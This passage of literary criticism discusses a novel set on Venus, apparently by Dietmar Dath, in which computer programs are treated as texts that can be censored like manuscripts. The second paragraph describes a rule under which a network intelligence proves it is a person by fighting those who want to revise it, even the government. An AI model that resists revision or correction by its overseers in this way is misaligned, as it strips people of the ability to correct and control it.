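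Dath then observes that computer programs are texts, which people and increasingly machines write, read, translate and sometimes interpret. Applied to the novel, this idea connects two offices that look separate, that of Nikolas's father, who steers culture, and that of Christensen, who writes programs. If a network intelligence is also a text, changing a manuscript and changing a citizen become technically similar acts, although a censored program, unlike a censored author, may not remember what was removed.

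The rule also requires such a program to prove that it is a person by fighting the people who want to revise it. On Venus those people may be the government. In that case, the program could establish its claim to equal rights only by becoming one of the internal enemies against whom the regime uses harsh measures.
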